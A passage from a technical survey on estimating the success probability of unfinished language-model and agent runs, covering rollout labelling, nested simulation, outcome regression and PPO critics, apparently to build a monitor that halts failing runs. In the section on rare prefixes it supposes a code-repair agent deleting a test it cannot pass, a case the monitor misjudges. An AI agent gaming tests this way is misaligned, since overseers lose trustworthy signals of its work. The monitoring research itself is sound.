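SCAN reduces the noise mainly by choosing which solutions to label. It first measures how often the completer solves each question from scratch, which estimates the completer's V_0, and keeps the questions with a high success rate. Correct answers to those questions go into the training set without further rollouts. Wrong answers get rollouts step by step, stopping at the first step from which every rollout fails. A ten-step solution could otherwise need 80 rollouts. Ding and colleagues report that the method needs about 6% of the usual inference compute.

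SCAN then uses hard labels for most steps, but switches to soft labels close to the predicted mistake, because rollouts often misplace it by a step or two. It divides these soft labels by V_0, the success rate from scratch, and caps the result at 1. For example, if 30% of rollouts succeed from a step and the completer solves the question from scratch 60% of the time, the label is 0.5. This adjusts for the completer's ability, but the label is no longer a probability of success. A prefix whose success rate has stayed at V_0 gets a label of 1, however low V_0 is.

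On ProcessBench, SCAN lowered the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of this improvement probably comes from leaving out questions that are hard for the completer, so it may not carry over to a monitor that has to score every run.

The paper's headline result is a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1 on finding the first mistake, where F1 combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on fully correct ones. The 19.9 comes from a model that wasn't trained as a process reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cleaner labels. A better test compares two models, each trained on 100,000 samples with additional supervision from a larger model. F1 was 52.5 without SCAN's noise reduction and 60.8 with it.

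Xie and colleagues kept the hard questions and looked for misleading rollouts instead. For seven completers, they compared hard labels from eight rollouts with human step labels, and the two agreed only 61–67% of the time. Larger completers did not improve agreement, which was 63.1% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 66.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths.

A language model then checked whether each successful rollout had reached the right answer by revising the step in question. If so, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B as both completer and judge, the labels' agreement with people rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, and their F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685. No combination of completer and judge exceeded 71.0% agreement.

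To reduce the remaining noise, Xie and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels and replaced any label that differed strongly from the model's score. They then retrained the model and repeated the process with smaller thresholds for that difference. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. A step in one solution treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model trained on the original labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8.

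The gains were smaller when the models chose the best of eight answers. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%, but taking the most common answer gave 75.8%. Discarding self-corrected rollouts would be a mistake for a monitor that predicts outcomes, because it counts real recoveries as failures and pushes the estimate below V.

### Spreading a budget over many prefixes

Suppose we can run B rollouts in total and want to know what share of step-50 prefixes have a value below 0.2. We can sample many prefixes with a few rollouts each, or fewer prefixes with more rollouts each. This kind of two-stage sampling is called *nested simulation* in finance and operations research. For example, a bank may want to know the probability that its portfolio will lose more than a certain amount over the next month. It simulates many states of the market a month from now, then simulates further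 paths from each state to estimate what the portfolio would be worth. The market states correspond to our prefixes, and the further paths to our rollouts.

With too few rollouts per prefix, noise alone pushes estimated values across the threshold. If every prefix had a true value of 0.3, none would be below 0.2, but with eight rollouts each, about 26% would have at most one success and so appear to be below it. Adding more prefixes would only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise. With 64 rollouts per prefix, the figure falls to about 3%.

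Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out how to balance the two sources of error. With n prefixes and m rollouts each, the bias is about A/m and the variance about C/n, where A and C are constants that depend on the problem. Since n = B/m, the mean squared error is about

A²/m² + Cm/B

This is smallest when m = (2A²B/C)^(1/3). The number of rollouts per prefix should grow in proportion to B^(1/3), and the number of prefixes in proportion to B^(2/3). If 400 prefixes with 20 rollouts each is the best use of 8,000 rollouts, then 64,000 rollouts should go to 1,600 prefixes with 40 each. That eightfold increase halves the typical error, whereas in ordinary sampling it would divide the error by about 2.8.

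Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) note in *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* that this rule assumes nothing about how the value depends on a scenario's features. But Gordy and Juneja's derivation assumes that the values and the sampling errors have smooth probability distributions. Averages of a few 0/1 outcomes do not have smooth distributions, so the rule is approximate when the outcome is success or failure.

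If similar prefixes have similar values, a rollout from one also helps estimate the others' values. *Smooth Nested Simulation* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2022) fits a smooth function of the prefixes' features to all the outcomes together. If the value is smooth enough in those features, about one rollout per prefix is sufficient, and the typical error shrinks like B^(−1/2) for B rollouts in total, as in ordinary sampling. More features require a smoother function, and without enough smoothness the method can do worse than averaging each prefix's rollouts separately. Language models may not meet this condition, since Ko and colleagues saw a single token cut the estimated value from 0.69 to 0.34. The value could still be smooth in the features if they also change sharply at such tokens.

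In *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) reuse the same continuations for every scenario, weighting each by how likely it would have been in that scenario. This would be difficult with long text. If each of a continuation's 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely after a new prefix than after the one it was sampled from, the whole continuation is more than 20,000 times less likely, so a few continuations would receive nearly all the weight.

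The best allocation of rollouts also depends on which summary we want. *A Tutorial on Nested Simulation* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) describes methods that give more rollouts to scenarios whose values are near a threshold or whose estimates are noisier. If the threshold is 0.2, a prefix with two successes in eight rollouts needs more sampling, but one with seven does not. To estimate the variance of the true values, a small fixed number of rollouts per prefix is enough, whatever the total budget. One method takes two outcomes, Y₁ and Y₂, from one prefix and a third, Y₃, from another, then averages Y₁(Y₂ − Y₃) over many such triples.

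If both prefixes in each triple come from separate attempts at the same task, this average estimates E[(V_t − V_0)²], which measures how much the runs themselves have revealed about the outcome. We could use it to test whether attempts at the same task already differ in value after a few tokens, without measuring any one attempt's value accurately, but the test would still take a lot of data. If all the values were near 0.5, 10,000 triples would give a standard error of about 0.005. A typical spread of 0.1 between attempts corresponds to a variance of 0.01, only twice that error.

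These budget rules apply to summaries over many prefixes and do not make the estimate for a single prefix more precise. In the example with 20 rollouts per prefix, the estimate for a prefix with a value of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.10, however many other prefixes we sample. With one rollout per prefix, each prefix's own estimate is 0 or 1, and any better estimate must come from a model fitted across prefixes. Ordinary finished runs provide that one rollout without extra sampling, because each run's outcome is a sampled outcome for every prefix it passed through.

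## Estimating value by regression on final outcomes

A model fitted to finished runs can estimate the value of a new prefix without sampling continuations, which can save a lot of compute. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network for the Go program AlphaGo to predict the winner from a board position. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of 100 games played out by AlphaGo's strongest policy, and used 15,000 times less computation.

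### From single outcomes to probabilities

To build such a predictor for the repair agent, we would:

1. let the agent finish many runs and record whether each patch worked;
2. cut each run at one or more checkpoints;
3. label each prefix with the final outcome of its run;
4. fit a function of the prefix that minimises the mean squared difference from these labels;
5. apply the function to the prefix of a new run.

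Every label is 0 or 1, but the best prediction usually lies in between. Suppose ten prefixes look identical to the predictor and six of their runs succeed. Predicting c for all ten gives a total squared error of 6(1 − c)² + 4c². This is 4 at c = 1 and is smallest, at 2.4, when c = 0.6, the observed success rate. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is also smallest at 0.6. Absolute error is smallest at c = 1, because more than half of the runs succeeded.

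In general, the expected squared error against outcomes is E[V(1 − V)] + E[(V − f)²], and the predictor affects only the second term. The predictor with the lowest squared error against outcomes therefore also has the lowest squared error against the true values. If the predictor's features can't distinguish a prefix with a value of 0.9 from one with a value of 0.3, and the two are equally common, it will predict 0.6 for both.

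Rohatgi and colleagues give three reasons why a fitted predictor differs from V: the data are finite, the chosen type of function may be unable to represent V, and training may not find the best function of that type. In one of their synthetic tasks, the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is very hard for neural networks to learn by gradient descent. At other positions the text reveals the answer, so the same predictor can be accurate at one checkpoint and poor at the next.

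*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that the last prefix of a trajectory already determines the label of the whole trajectory. A model trained only on whole-trajectory labels can therefore rely on that prefix and give meaningless scores to all the earlier ones.

### Choosing prefixes without using the future

We can select training prefixes by what they contain, but selecting them by their final outcome changes the values the predictor learns. For example, we can include twice as many prefixes that contain a failing test without changing the value of each one. If we instead include every failed run twice, a prefix with a value of 0.6 would get a fitted value of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43.

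This kind of selection is easy to introduce by accident. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a predictor for agent runs by cutting each run at a step chosen uniformly at random. Suppose that half of the runs that share a 10-step prefix succeed at step 40 and half fail at step 80. The chance of cutting at step 10 is 1/40 for the successes and 1/80 for the failures, so two thirds of the samples of this prefix would have the label 1, although its true value is 0.5. Weighting each sample by the length of its run would remove this bias.

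*Seer* (2026) trains a value model for research agents but leaves out runs that ended in an error or timeout without an answer. If 60 of 100 continuations end in a right answer, 20 in a wrong one and 20 in a timeout, the fitted value is 0.75 instead of 0.6. *Seer* also discounts more distant successes. With a discount of 2% per step, for example, a certain success 30 steps away would get a label of about 0.55. The paper acknowledges that the resulting scores rank prefixes by outcome and closeness to completion and are not calibrated probabilities of success.

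Logs from a system that already halts runs have a similar problem. The halted runs have no final outcome, and most of them were probably going badly. Dropping them from the data makes prefixes like theirs look more promising than they are.

### The error with a finite sample

Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum of K features, such as the number of steps used and whether the last test failed, with predictions clipped to lie between 0 and 1. We choose the weights by least squares on n independent prefixes. For 0/1 outcomes, a classical bound by Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk implies

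E[(f̂ − V)²] ≤ cK(log n + 1)/n + 8 min_w E[(w·φ − V)²]

Here f̂ is the fitted predictor, φ the list of features, w their weights and c a constant. The first term is the *estimation error*, which comes from learning K weights from noisy outcomes. It shrinks with more data and grows with more features. The second term comes from the *approximation error*, the mean squared error of the best possible weighted sum. Better features reduce it, but more data does not.

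Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, removed the logarithm and the factor of 8 on the approximation error:

E[(f̂ − V)²] ≤ 8K/n + min_w E[(w·φ − V)²]

Suppose 20 simple features of a repair run have an approximation error of 0.03, and 200 richer ones have an error of 0.01.

| Independent runs | Bound with 20 features | Bound with 200 features |
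|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.016 + 0.03 = 0.046 | 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 + 0.03 = 0.032 | 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.026 |

The bounds cross at 72,000 runs. In practice, the richer features would probably be worth using with far fewer runs, because the bound covers the worst possible distribution of features. In well-behaved problems, the estimation error is closer to σ²K/n, where σ² is the variance of the outcome given the prefix and is at most 0.25. With σ² = 0.25, the crossing is at 2,250 runs.

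The bound can be loose. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations with 10,000 runs, the first term is about 3.3, although the squared error cannot exceed 1. Such a probe may still work well, especially if training penalises large weights, but this bound doesn't explain why.

The bound also holds only on average over possible training sets. Mourtada and colleagues show that for some distributions, clipped least squares has a fixed chance of doing much worse than the best linear predictor. This doesn't show up in the average because clipping lets the method beat that predictor on other training sets. *Optimal stopping via reinforced regression* (Belomestny, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2018) quotes a version that holds with probability at least 1 − ε for a single training set. This version adds a term proportional to log(1/ε)/n and allows a constant factor on the approximation error.

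One method, developed for pricing financial options, reduces the approximation error by using the function fitted for one time point as an extra feature at the previous time point. In our case, the predictor for step 60 could become a feature of the predictor for step 50. This adds only one weight, and it should help if similar things determine the value at both steps.

Neural networks learn their own features, so K has no direct equivalent. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) proves a bound with the same two parts, but the logarithm of a *covering number* replaces K. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function the network can represent is close to at least one of them. This result assumes that training finds the network with the smallest squared error on the data, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

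### Many prefixes, few outcomes

These bounds require n independent examples. If we cut 1,000 runs at 50 checkpoints each, we get 50,000 labelled prefixes but only 1,000 outcomes. With 20 features, the first term of the bound would be 0.0032 for 50,000 independent examples and 0.16 for 1,000. The correct value for these prefixes is usually much closer to 0.16.

Successive Go positions differ by one stone and share the same winner. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, it memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo played against itself, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. (Go outcomes are coded as +1 and −1, so these figures are not comparable with Brier scores.) The gap between training and test error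 almost disappeared, as we would expect if shared outcomes had caused the memorisation, although the switch to self-play may also have affected the test error.

We can work out how much the labels overlap. For two checkpoints s < t in the same run, the noise in the earlier label is

Y − V_s = (Y − V_t) + (V_t − V_s)

The two parts on the right are uncorrelated, so the noise at the two checkpoints has a covariance of E[V_t(1 − V_t)]. In the earlier example of a run that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2, the noise variance is 0.25 at the start and 0.16 midway, so the correlation is 0.16/√(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.8. For estimating an average, the two prefixes give about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Cutting a run in several places is still useful because the predictor needs examples from different stages, but it adds little new information about outcomes.

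If the predictor must work on new tasks, the number of tasks also matters. For the two Django tasks, 64% of the outcome variance lay between tasks. At that share, 20 attempts at one task provide about as much information about the average success rate across tasks as 1.5 attempts at separate tasks (20/(1 + 19 × 0.64)). So 1,000 runs spread over 50 tasks would be about as informative as 76 independent runs. Repeated attempts are more useful for learning which events within a run matter, because they hold the task fixed.

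A flexible predictor can also memorise which tasks the agent usually solves. *Seer* puts all runs on the same question in either the training set or the validation set, so memorised questions can't improve the validation score. *Divergent Paths* tested its predictors on held-out tasks, stopping a run early if the predicted probability of either success or failure exceeded a threshold. On AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations, predictions for the stopped runs were close to chance at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the predictor still stopped 25% of runs, compared with 69% and 56% on the other benchmarks. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 80% of the predictions for those stopped runs would have been correct, so the predictor was overconfident on these new tasks.

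### Rare prefixes

A predictor can have a small mean squared error and still make large errors on rare prefixes. Suppose the repair agent has deleted a test it could not pass in 1% of prefixes. These prefixes have a true value of 0.2, but the predictor gives them 0.7 because all the remaining tests pass. This error adds only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the overall mean squared error, but these may be the runs that a monitor needs to catch.

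A bound on the average error is only a weak guarantee for such a group. If the overall mean squared error is at most B, all the error could fall on the 1%, where the mean squared error could then be as high as 100B. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1 on that group, we would need B = 0.0001. Even with no approximation error and only 20 features, the bound 8K/n would require 1.6 million independent runs. Collecting extra runs that pass through such prefixes would be more efficient, and it does not bias the fitted values because the prefixes are selected by their content.

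Small errors can also accumulate when a system uses the predictor to choose every token. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where a string succeeds if it contains no c. With a perfect value function, the system would choose a and b equally often. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the system chooses a about 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, this adds roughly 9.5 extra a's, about one standard deviation of the normal variation. The strings still succeed, but their distribution is clearly wrong. They also show that some natural conditions on the average error are too weak for any efficient algorithm to guarantee good samples. A monitor that only decides whether to halt does not steer the text in this way, but a single large error can still make it stop a good run.

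### When the policy changes

A fitted predictor estimates the value under the policy that produced its training runs. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two sources of error when another policy takes over. If V¹ is the value under the old policy and V² the value under the new one, then

f − V² = (f − V¹) + (V¹ − V²)

More data from the old policy can reduce only the first part. Suppose an upgrade raises the agent's chance of success from a certain prefix from 0.3 to 0.6. A perfect predictor for the old agent would still predict 0.3, and a rule that stops runs below 0.4 would halt runs that usually succeed. *Seer* trains on runs by several different models. A predictor trained on data like this, if it can't identify which model is running, learns an average of the models' success rates, weighted by how often each model produced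 similar prefixes.

The new policy may also reach prefixes that were rare in the training data, where the predictor's errors may be large. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this problem for reward models, which score finished answers. It refits the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to training answers that the new policy is more likely to write. Refitting once every several policy updates was enough to improve results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. For unfinished outputs, the weights would also have to account for the continuation, and they vary enormously when continuations are long.

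Scores can remain accurate while a policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward over 25,600 answers per run while reinforcement learning changed Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward stayed calibrated and slightly cautious throughout. But these answers were finished, so their correctness did not depend on the policy and V¹ − V² was zero. The value of an unfinished output can change with the policy, which can make its score inaccurate. Recalibration can help. Park and colleagues used it to bring the average error of process reward models close to zero across several models and datasets.

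### Regress-later estimators

The methods above predict the outcome from features of the prefix, an approach that financial mathematicians call *regress-now*. *Regress-later* first fits the outcome to features of the finished trajectory, then replaces each feature with its exact expected value given the prefix.

For example, suppose we toss a fair coin 100 times, adding 1 to a total for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, and the outcome is the square of the final total. After 60 tosses with a total of S, the expected outcome is S² + 40. Regress-now would need many runs to average out the randomness of the last 40 tosses. Regress-later fits the outcome to the final total and its square. Three runs with different final totals are enough to find the weights exactly, because the final total determines the outcome. The formula for the expected square then gives S² + 40.

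*Fast Convergence of Regress-Later Estimates in Least Squares Monte Carlo* (Beutner, Pelsser and Schweizer, 2013) shows that the mean squared error of regress-now can't shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of runs, even with the right features. It also gives an example where the error of regress-later shrinks at almost 1/n², so ten times as many runs reduce it nearly a hundredfold. The only noise in a regress-later fit is the part of the outcome that the features miss, which shrinks as we add features. The example assumes that the outcome varies smoothly with the final state, which a 0/1 outcome does not.

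The first stage of regress-later seems well suited to text, because whether a patch works depends only on the final code, while its chance of working at step 50 can depend on everything the agent has done. The second stage is harder, because it requires the expected values at step 50 of features of the final output. Suppose one feature is whether the final patch edits the right file. Its expected value at step 50 is the probability that the agent will end up editing that file, which is just as hard to compute as the probability of success. Estimating it by sampling continuations would bring back the noise and computation of rollouts.

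Bender and Schweizer (2020), in *'Regression Anytime' with Brute-Force SVD Truncation*, say this need for exact expectations is one reason regress-later has not replaced regress-now even in finance. Another is that clipping the fitted function, which stabilises regress-now, generally makes the exact calculation impossible. Their method uses features of both the present and the future state, and controls unstable fits differently. It is practical up to about ten dimensions, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in a language model's activations.

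For text, computing an exact expectation requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 20 tokens left, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) avoids this sum by approximating the language model with a hidden Markov model, in which the future text depends on the past only through a hidden state with a limited number of values. The calculation can then sum over those states one token at a time. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a neural network to adapt such a model to the text so far. This method can compute the probability that the text will end within the next k tokens, contain a certain keyword, or receive a "toxic" label from a suitably simple classifier.

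These probabilities are exact for the hidden Markov model, so their accuracy for the language model depends on how well the hidden Markov model approximates it. They can be computed only for outcomes simple enough to combine with the token-by-token calculation. Passing a hidden test suite is not that simple, so regression on features of the prefix remains the practical choice for the repair agent.

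## How critics in language models are trained and what they miss

A critic estimates the same expected outcome as the regressions above, but it trains while the policy is still changing. In the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a model writes a batch of answers and a checker scores them. PPO then makes each token more likely if the answer scored above the critic's estimate at that point, and less likely if it scored below. The score minus the estimate is the token's *advantage*. If the repair agent succeeds, for a score of 1, from a prefix where the critic estimated 0.6, the next action has an advantage of +0.4.

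Many developers train without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at each prompt and compares each outcome with the group's average. That average estimates only V_0, the value at the start of an attempt, so every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A critic can improve on this if its estimates track how the value changes during an attempt, which a monitor must also do.

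Successful policy training is weak evidence that a critic predicts final outcomes well. When the advantage is the final outcome minus the critic's estimate, the estimate doesn't change the average update because it depends only on the prefix, at least before PPO's limits on update size are applied. A poor critic makes the updates noisier, but the policy can still improve.

### Final outcomes and later estimates

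A critic can learn from the final outcome, as in ordinary regression, with every prefix of a successful run labeled 1. In *temporal-difference learning*, it instead learns from its own estimate one step later, since the true value of a prefix equals the average of the true values one step later.

The critic's estimate at a later step is a much less noisy training label than the final outcome. Suppose the value at step 50 is 0.5 and will move to 0.52 or 0.48 at the next step with equal probability. As a label for step 50, the final outcome has a variance of 0.25, while the next value has a variance of 0.0004. But the critic has only an estimate of the next value. If that estimate is 0.2 too high, the label for step 50 is also 0.2 too high, and more data at step 50 won't correct it.

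A parameter λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two kinds of label. If f_t is the critic's estimate at step t and T is the last step before the outcome Y, the label is

(1 − λ)(f_{t+1} + λf_{t+2} + … + λ^{T−t−1}f_T) + λ^{T−t}Y

With λ = 1 the label is the final outcome, and with λ = 0 it is the next estimate. For example, suppose the next two estimates are 0.6 and 0.8 and the run then fails. With λ = 0.5 the label is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. Lowering λ reduces the label's variance but adds more of the critic's own error. PPO computes advantages by subtracting f_t from the same mixture, and can use a different λ for them.

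In long texts, even a λ close to 1 almost removes the outcome from the early labels. With λ = 0.99, the outcome has a weight of about 0.00004 in the label for a token 1,000 steps before the end. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should lead it to solve nearly all of them. With a modified version of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. Restricting the critic's estimates to between 0 and 1 helped, as did training the critic on final outcomes while keeping λ = 0.99 for the advantages.

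Before that last change, the critic's estimates explained nearly all the variance in its labels, although policy training was unstable. The labels consisted mostly of the critic's own earlier estimates, so the critic could easily match them even when they were wrong. A close fit to such labels is therefore weak evidence that the critic estimates the value accurately.

One compromise is to set λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for the advantages, where L is the length of the answer. The outcome then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, however long the answer is. Qi and colleagues preferred α = 0.4, which gives a weight of 8%. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, used α = 1.5, which gives 51%. Both groups trained the critic itself on final outcomes.

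The outcomes used to train a critic must include answers that ran out of tokens. When *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) left these truncated answers out of both policy and critic training, the critic learned the expected score among only the answers that finish. Scores among finished answers rose, but the share of truncated answers approached 100%. Training was more stable when the critic trained on truncated answers and only the policy updates excluded them.

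### When temporal differences help

Temporal-difference learning can reduce error when trajectories that start differently pass through the same later states. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click on any version reach the same checkout page, where a few buy.

Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% click, and 10% of those buy. The direct estimate for a version is the fraction of its visitors who buy, which is based on about five sales. Temporal-difference learning multiplies that version's click rate by a purchase rate estimated from the 5,000 clicks across all versions. The mean squared error of this estimate is about a tenth that of the direct estimate.

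Cheikhi and Russo prove a general result for systems with a finite number of states, where the estimator keeps a separate value for each state. As the data grow, the ratio of the two mean squared errors approaches

error of temporal differences / error of direct estimation → Σ w(s′) × C(s, s′)

Here, s is the state whose value we want, and s′ ranges over s itself and the states that can follow it. C(s, s′) is the share of visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. The weights w(s′) sum to 1 and are larger for states that trajectories often visit after s and where the next step changes the expected outcome a lot. In the shop example, about 90% of the weight is on the checkout page, where 1% of arrivals come from any one version. The other 10% is on the version's own page, where the share is 100%. The ratio is therefore about 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or roughly 0.1.

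Temporal differences can help even more with estimating the difference between two values, which matters for advantages. If two trajectories soon reach a common state, both value estimates include the same estimate for that state, so its error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In simulations with five states at each of up to 120 steps, temporal differences cut the mean squared error about fivefold for single values and up to a hundredfold for the difference between two values.

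These gains depend on the shared state containing everything that affects the outcome. If some versions of the page attract visitors who are less likely to buy once they reach checkout, pooling the purchase rates across versions biases the estimates.

### Why text offers little to share

A prefix of text contains its whole history, so every run that reaches a given prefix has passed through all its earlier prefixes. All the shares C(s, s′) are therefore 1, and temporal-difference learning with a separate entry for each prefix gains nothing.

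For example, say five of eight attempts at a problem succeed. Each attempt soon reaches prefixes that no other attempt shares, and the entries for those prefixes equal that attempt's outcome, 0 or 1. Averaging these entries back to the prompt gives 5/8, the same as averaging the outcomes directly. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point about the shop, where the advantage disappears if the state at checkout also records which version the visitor saw.

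Any gain for text must therefore come from a representation that treats different prefixes as similar. For example, two repair runs may reach identical code through different edits, and a critic whose features describe only the code could learn from both runs what usually happens next. But this critic would miss any mistaken diagnosis in the agent's history, which can affect what the agent does because it rereads that history at every step.

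Ordinary regression on outcomes also pools prefixes with similar features, so it is unclear how much temporal-difference learning adds. The theorem covers the case where each state has its own table entry. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance accuracy against forgetting when the representation is learned from data.

### Critics mostly learn the difficulty of the prompt

In practice, the estimates of standard critics stay close to V_0. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to measure this. One part contains reference values, each estimated from 20 rollouts, for about 5,000 prefixes from roughly 1,000 maths problems. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy so the critic did not have to adapt to a changing policy.

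On data it had not trained on, the critic had a mean absolute error of 0.161 with λ = 1 and 0.169 with λ = 0.95. Using the average outcome of 40 attempts at the same problem as the estimate for every prefix gave an error of 0.164. Even on its training data, the critic's errors were 0.152 and 0.158. Its estimates were nearly identical to the group averages.

The reference values are noisy too, so part of these errors comes from them and not from the estimators. When the true value is 0.5, the mean of 20 rollouts is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would show an error of that size. This noise affects both the critic and the group average, so it does not explain why their errors are so close.

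In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how values change within an answer. They took 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base during PPO training and ran 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points along every answer. The average result of the continuations often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates hardly moved, a problem they called *value flattening*. The jumps are too large to be sampling noise, since even at V = 0.5 an average of 128 continuations has a standard error of only about 0.04.

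In a related test, the direction of small changes in the critic's estimates was also close to random. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found that the critic's estimate and the rollout value changed in the same direction 50.3% of the time at the first training checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. When one answer went from a correct step to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution, the rollout value fell by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

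A monitor built on such a critic could rank tasks well and still have a within-task AUROC near 0.5. At step 50 of the repair agent's run, the monitor's estimate would be close to the one we had before the run started.

### Testing the explanation for flattening

Li and colleagues attribute flattening partly to the loss itself. When every position in an answer has the same label Y, the average squared error splits into two terms:

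(1/T) Σ (f_t − Y)² = (f̄ − Y)² + (1/T) Σ (f_t − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the critic's average estimate over the answer. The last term grows when the estimates vary within the answer, so they call it an "implicit variance penalty".

The identity is correct, but it does not make flat estimates optimal. The table gives the expected loss over the first two points of the earlier example, where a run starts with a value of 0.5, moves to 0.8 or 0.2, and then finishes.

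| Critic | Error of the average estimate | Variation within the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.205 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Following the true value adds 0.0225 to the variance term and subtracts 0.0675 from the other. By the usual least-squares argument, the true values minimise the loss in general over the whole population of runs. So flattening must come from limited data, limited capacity or the way training searches for the minimum.

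Limited data could easily hide changes within an answer. For a critic with a linear output layer, Zhou and colleagues show that the average squared size of the gradient from a prefix is proportional to

(f − V)² + Var(Y | prefix)

As in the Brier score, outcome noise is often much larger than the estimator's error. The noise averages to zero over enough answers, but each training batch has only a few hundred answers, and all the tokens in an answer share one outcome. A prompt's difficulty should be easier to learn because it affects every token of every attempt.

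Zhou and colleagues reduce the imbalance by giving less weight to prompts whose outcomes vary more. The optimum for each prefix is still its true value. Combined with two other changes, including the treatment of truncated answers described above, this improved the best validation scores over PPO by a relative 15% on a coding task, 2% on maths and 9% on search, with one run per method. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) addresses the noise more directly. It fixes the policy, estimates values through repeated simulations in a tree search, and trains a value model on those estimates instead of single outcomes. This requires more sampling, but the training target stays fixed.

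There is also evidence that critics are limited by their capacity. Qi and colleagues gave the critic, but not the policy, the reference answer to each problem. This didn't change the true value, because the problem already determines its answer, but the critic explained more of the variance in outcomes. Apparently, some of the critic's difficulty was in working out the answer. A live monitor would usually have no reference answer.

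Larger critics do not necessarily help. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the values of one fixed policy. The errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between random seeds. They argue that the problem is the limited number of sequential operations in one pass through a transformer, and cite constructed tasks whose values probably can't be computed in one pass. Those tasks are worst cases, so they don't show that a single pass is too little to evaluate ordinary maths solutions. The variation between seeds suggests that optimisation also matters, since it appeared among critics with the same size and training procedure.

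### What happens with fewer labels

Li and colleagues got better estimates by training the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus one near the end of long answers. At the three main positions, the mean squared error in how values varied around each answer's average fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. This suggests that too few labels don't cause flattening, since removing most of them should then have made it worse.

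Their explanation is that neighbouring tokens have nearly the same internal representation and therefore produce nearly the same gradients for the critic. They measured this similarity and found that it declined with distance between tokens. Since the network and the type of outcome label were unchanged, the improvement suggests that the original training failed to use capacity the critic already had. However, each critic was trained alongside its own policy, so the two had somewhat different values to predict. The reported errors are also at the positions where the new critic received its labels.

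The policy's average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks also rose, from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion one. Performance was similar with three to eight positions, but with 16 or 64 it fell back towards that of ordinary PPO.

But three randomly placed positions gave only 36.6%, slightly worse than PPO. Neither part of the explanation easily accounts for this, because random placement also leaves just three estimates in the variance term, and three random positions in an answer thousands of tokens long are usually far apart. Something else about the fixed positions must matter, perhaps regular coverage of the later part of the answer. Adding the position near the end cut repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

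Placing labels at fractions of an answer's final length also gives more weight to tokens in short answers. This can bias the fitted values in the same way as cutting each run at a random step.

### Pooling attempts at the same prompt

Another remedy is to create the shared states that text lacks. *Numca*, one of two methods by Chen and colleagues, represents a partial maths solution by the set of numbers that have appeared in it, and averages the final outcomes of all attempts that reached the same set. For example, if several attempts at a problem have derived 12 and 35, Numca treats them as having reached the same point, whatever words they used.

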